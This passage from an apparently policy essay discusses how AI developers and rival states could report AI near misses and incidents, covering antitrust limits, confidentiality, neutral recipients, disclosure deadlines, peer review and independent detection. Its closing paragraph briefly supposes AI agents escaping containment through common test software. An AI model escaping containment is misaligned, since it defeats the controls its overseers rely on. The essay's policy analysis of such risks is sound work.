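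Altman told a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees what in such a "huge national security issue", and intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. A pause limits what China could steal, but one of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause would use up much of the time defenders gain from an early discovery. Withholding the attacks until people have replaced the weak systems is much easier to justify.

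The pause also raises *S* for the next company. A laboratory that had found the same weaknesses and told nobody might still be working on them. If companies conclude that reporting a discovery means losing control of the research, some will search less thoroughly or wait longer to report.

### Antitrust limits

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, so lawyers worry when rival companies discuss their plans. A company can usually tell a competitor about a security flaw without legal trouble, but agreeing with the competitor to delay a model until both have fixed the flaw is riskier, even if the motive is safety.

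On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. The suit gives cautious lawyers another reason to advise against contact between competitors, even though it isn't about incident reports.

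*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes an exemption modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. The draft would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". On its face, it wouldn't cover agreements on prices or release dates, which seems the right limit. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker, but it can't stop a private lawsuit like the one in September.

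Even without the legal risk, developers would still face a commercial risk in sharing near misses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that American insurers are already allowed to pool claims data, and that competition is the main obstacle. It argues that any voluntary system is unlikely to get developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputation, and concludes that some disclosure will have to be compulsory. Compulsory reporting to a regulator also largely avoids the antitrust problem, because it requires no agreement between competitors.

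### Remedies for concealment

Fines can work on companies but are hard to impose on nuclear-armed states. In the example, removing the penalty raises the chance of discovery needed to make reporting worthwhile from 30% to 90%. But if confidentiality halves the loss from reporting, from 10 to 5, and the help received rises from 1 to 4, the figure falls to (5 − 4) ÷ 10, or 10%. For states, making reporting less harmful and more useful to them may therefore work better than threatening punishment.

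Using a neutral recipient is one way to make reporting less risky. The NSA was a poor choice because a code-breaking agency may want to use a weakness before anyone repairs it. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that the civilian standards agency, NIST, should speak for the government instead, and that independent cryptographers should receive briefings and be free to talk about them. Between states, the recipient could be a small international office with staff from both sides, but each government would still have to trust it not to leak.

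Reports without technical detail reveal less if they leak, and they can still be useful. After the December announcement, network operators could start replacing old encryption without knowing how the attack worked. But the announcement also left out which algorithms were weak. Some experts guessed that a widely used type called elliptic-curve cryptography was affected, and bitcoin fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. A report without technical detail should still include which systems are at risk, how soon their owners must act, and the date of the next update.

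Delayed publication works best with a fixed end date, because without one officials can always find a reason to wait. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. Replacing encryption takes longer, and Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. A government could set a similar date for publication and have to justify any extension.

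Rivals may also be more willing to disclose information if they receive similar information in return. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published the results on the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. Limiting the exchange to public models kept the risk low but excluded unreleased models, which matter most for early warning.

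States could exchange near-miss reports on a fixed day each month, with a signed statement when they had nothing to report. As with missile notices, a regular schedule would make a missing report noticeable. A government that wanted to hide an incident would also have to lie outright, which is more damaging when discovered than silence.

A promise not to punish is hard to keep between states, because each decides for itself how to respond. The International Health Regulations didn't stop countries from banning travel from South Africa after it reported the Omicron variant in 2021. Such a promise is also hardest to accept when reporting an accident would expose a serious violation. Only something close to an amnesty could have persuaded the Soviet Union to admit the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, but an amnesty would have excused a banned weapons programme. For AI, one compromise would be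 to rule out sanctions for an accident that a state reports within 24 hours, and to offer lighter sanctions for a breach of a red line if the state also lets inspectors confirm that the activity has stopped.

Nuclear operators rely on closed peer review, in which engineers from other plants inspect a site and give their findings to its managers but not to the public. American companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for this purpose in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, and operators worldwide set up a similar association in 1989. Closed review suits an industry in which one company's accident can lead to tighter rules for everyone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly says reporting is likely to work better where the people who report share an interest in the risk. But private pressure can be slow. INPO had criticised the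 Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. AI companies could review each other's test environments, provided that a regulator could step in when a company ignored the results.

Independent detection is the only remedy that doesn't depend on the reporter's goodwill, and it makes the others work better by raising *p*. Swedish radiation monitors detected fallout from Chernobyl in this way. Victims of AI incidents already detect some of them, as Hugging Face did, but they can't see near misses that stay inside a laboratory. If inspectors checked one month in ten of a developer's records and reliably recognised the near misses in them, they would provide the 10% chance of discovery in the example without a penalty. Such inspections would be far harder to arrange between rival states.

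### What rivals can share safely

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of safety research by whether cooperation might advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | Main worry | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or one side builds in a way to cheat | Easier |
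| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A state shapes the standard to favour its own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Shared software for safety research | The same tools help to build more capable models | Harder |
| Evaluations | Tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons | The tests reveal sensitive knowledge | Harder |

Some of these worries have practical answers. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them, so that neither side can easily hide a back door. They don't rule out cooperation in the two harder areas.

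Their favourable view of incident standards applies mainly to the blank reporting form. Two governments can agree on what counts as a near miss without revealing anything, but a completed report may expose a model's abilities or a weakness in a country's networks. The cryptographic findings would be among the hardest to share, because a rival could use them to read other people's messages.

Containment failures look like a more promising subject for reports between rivals. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental explosion, and American officials could explain the locks without revealing how the weapons worked. Similarly, if AI agents escaped through a common kind of test software, rivals would share an interest in preventing further escapes,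 and a developer could warn them and provide a fix without revealing how its agents worked.
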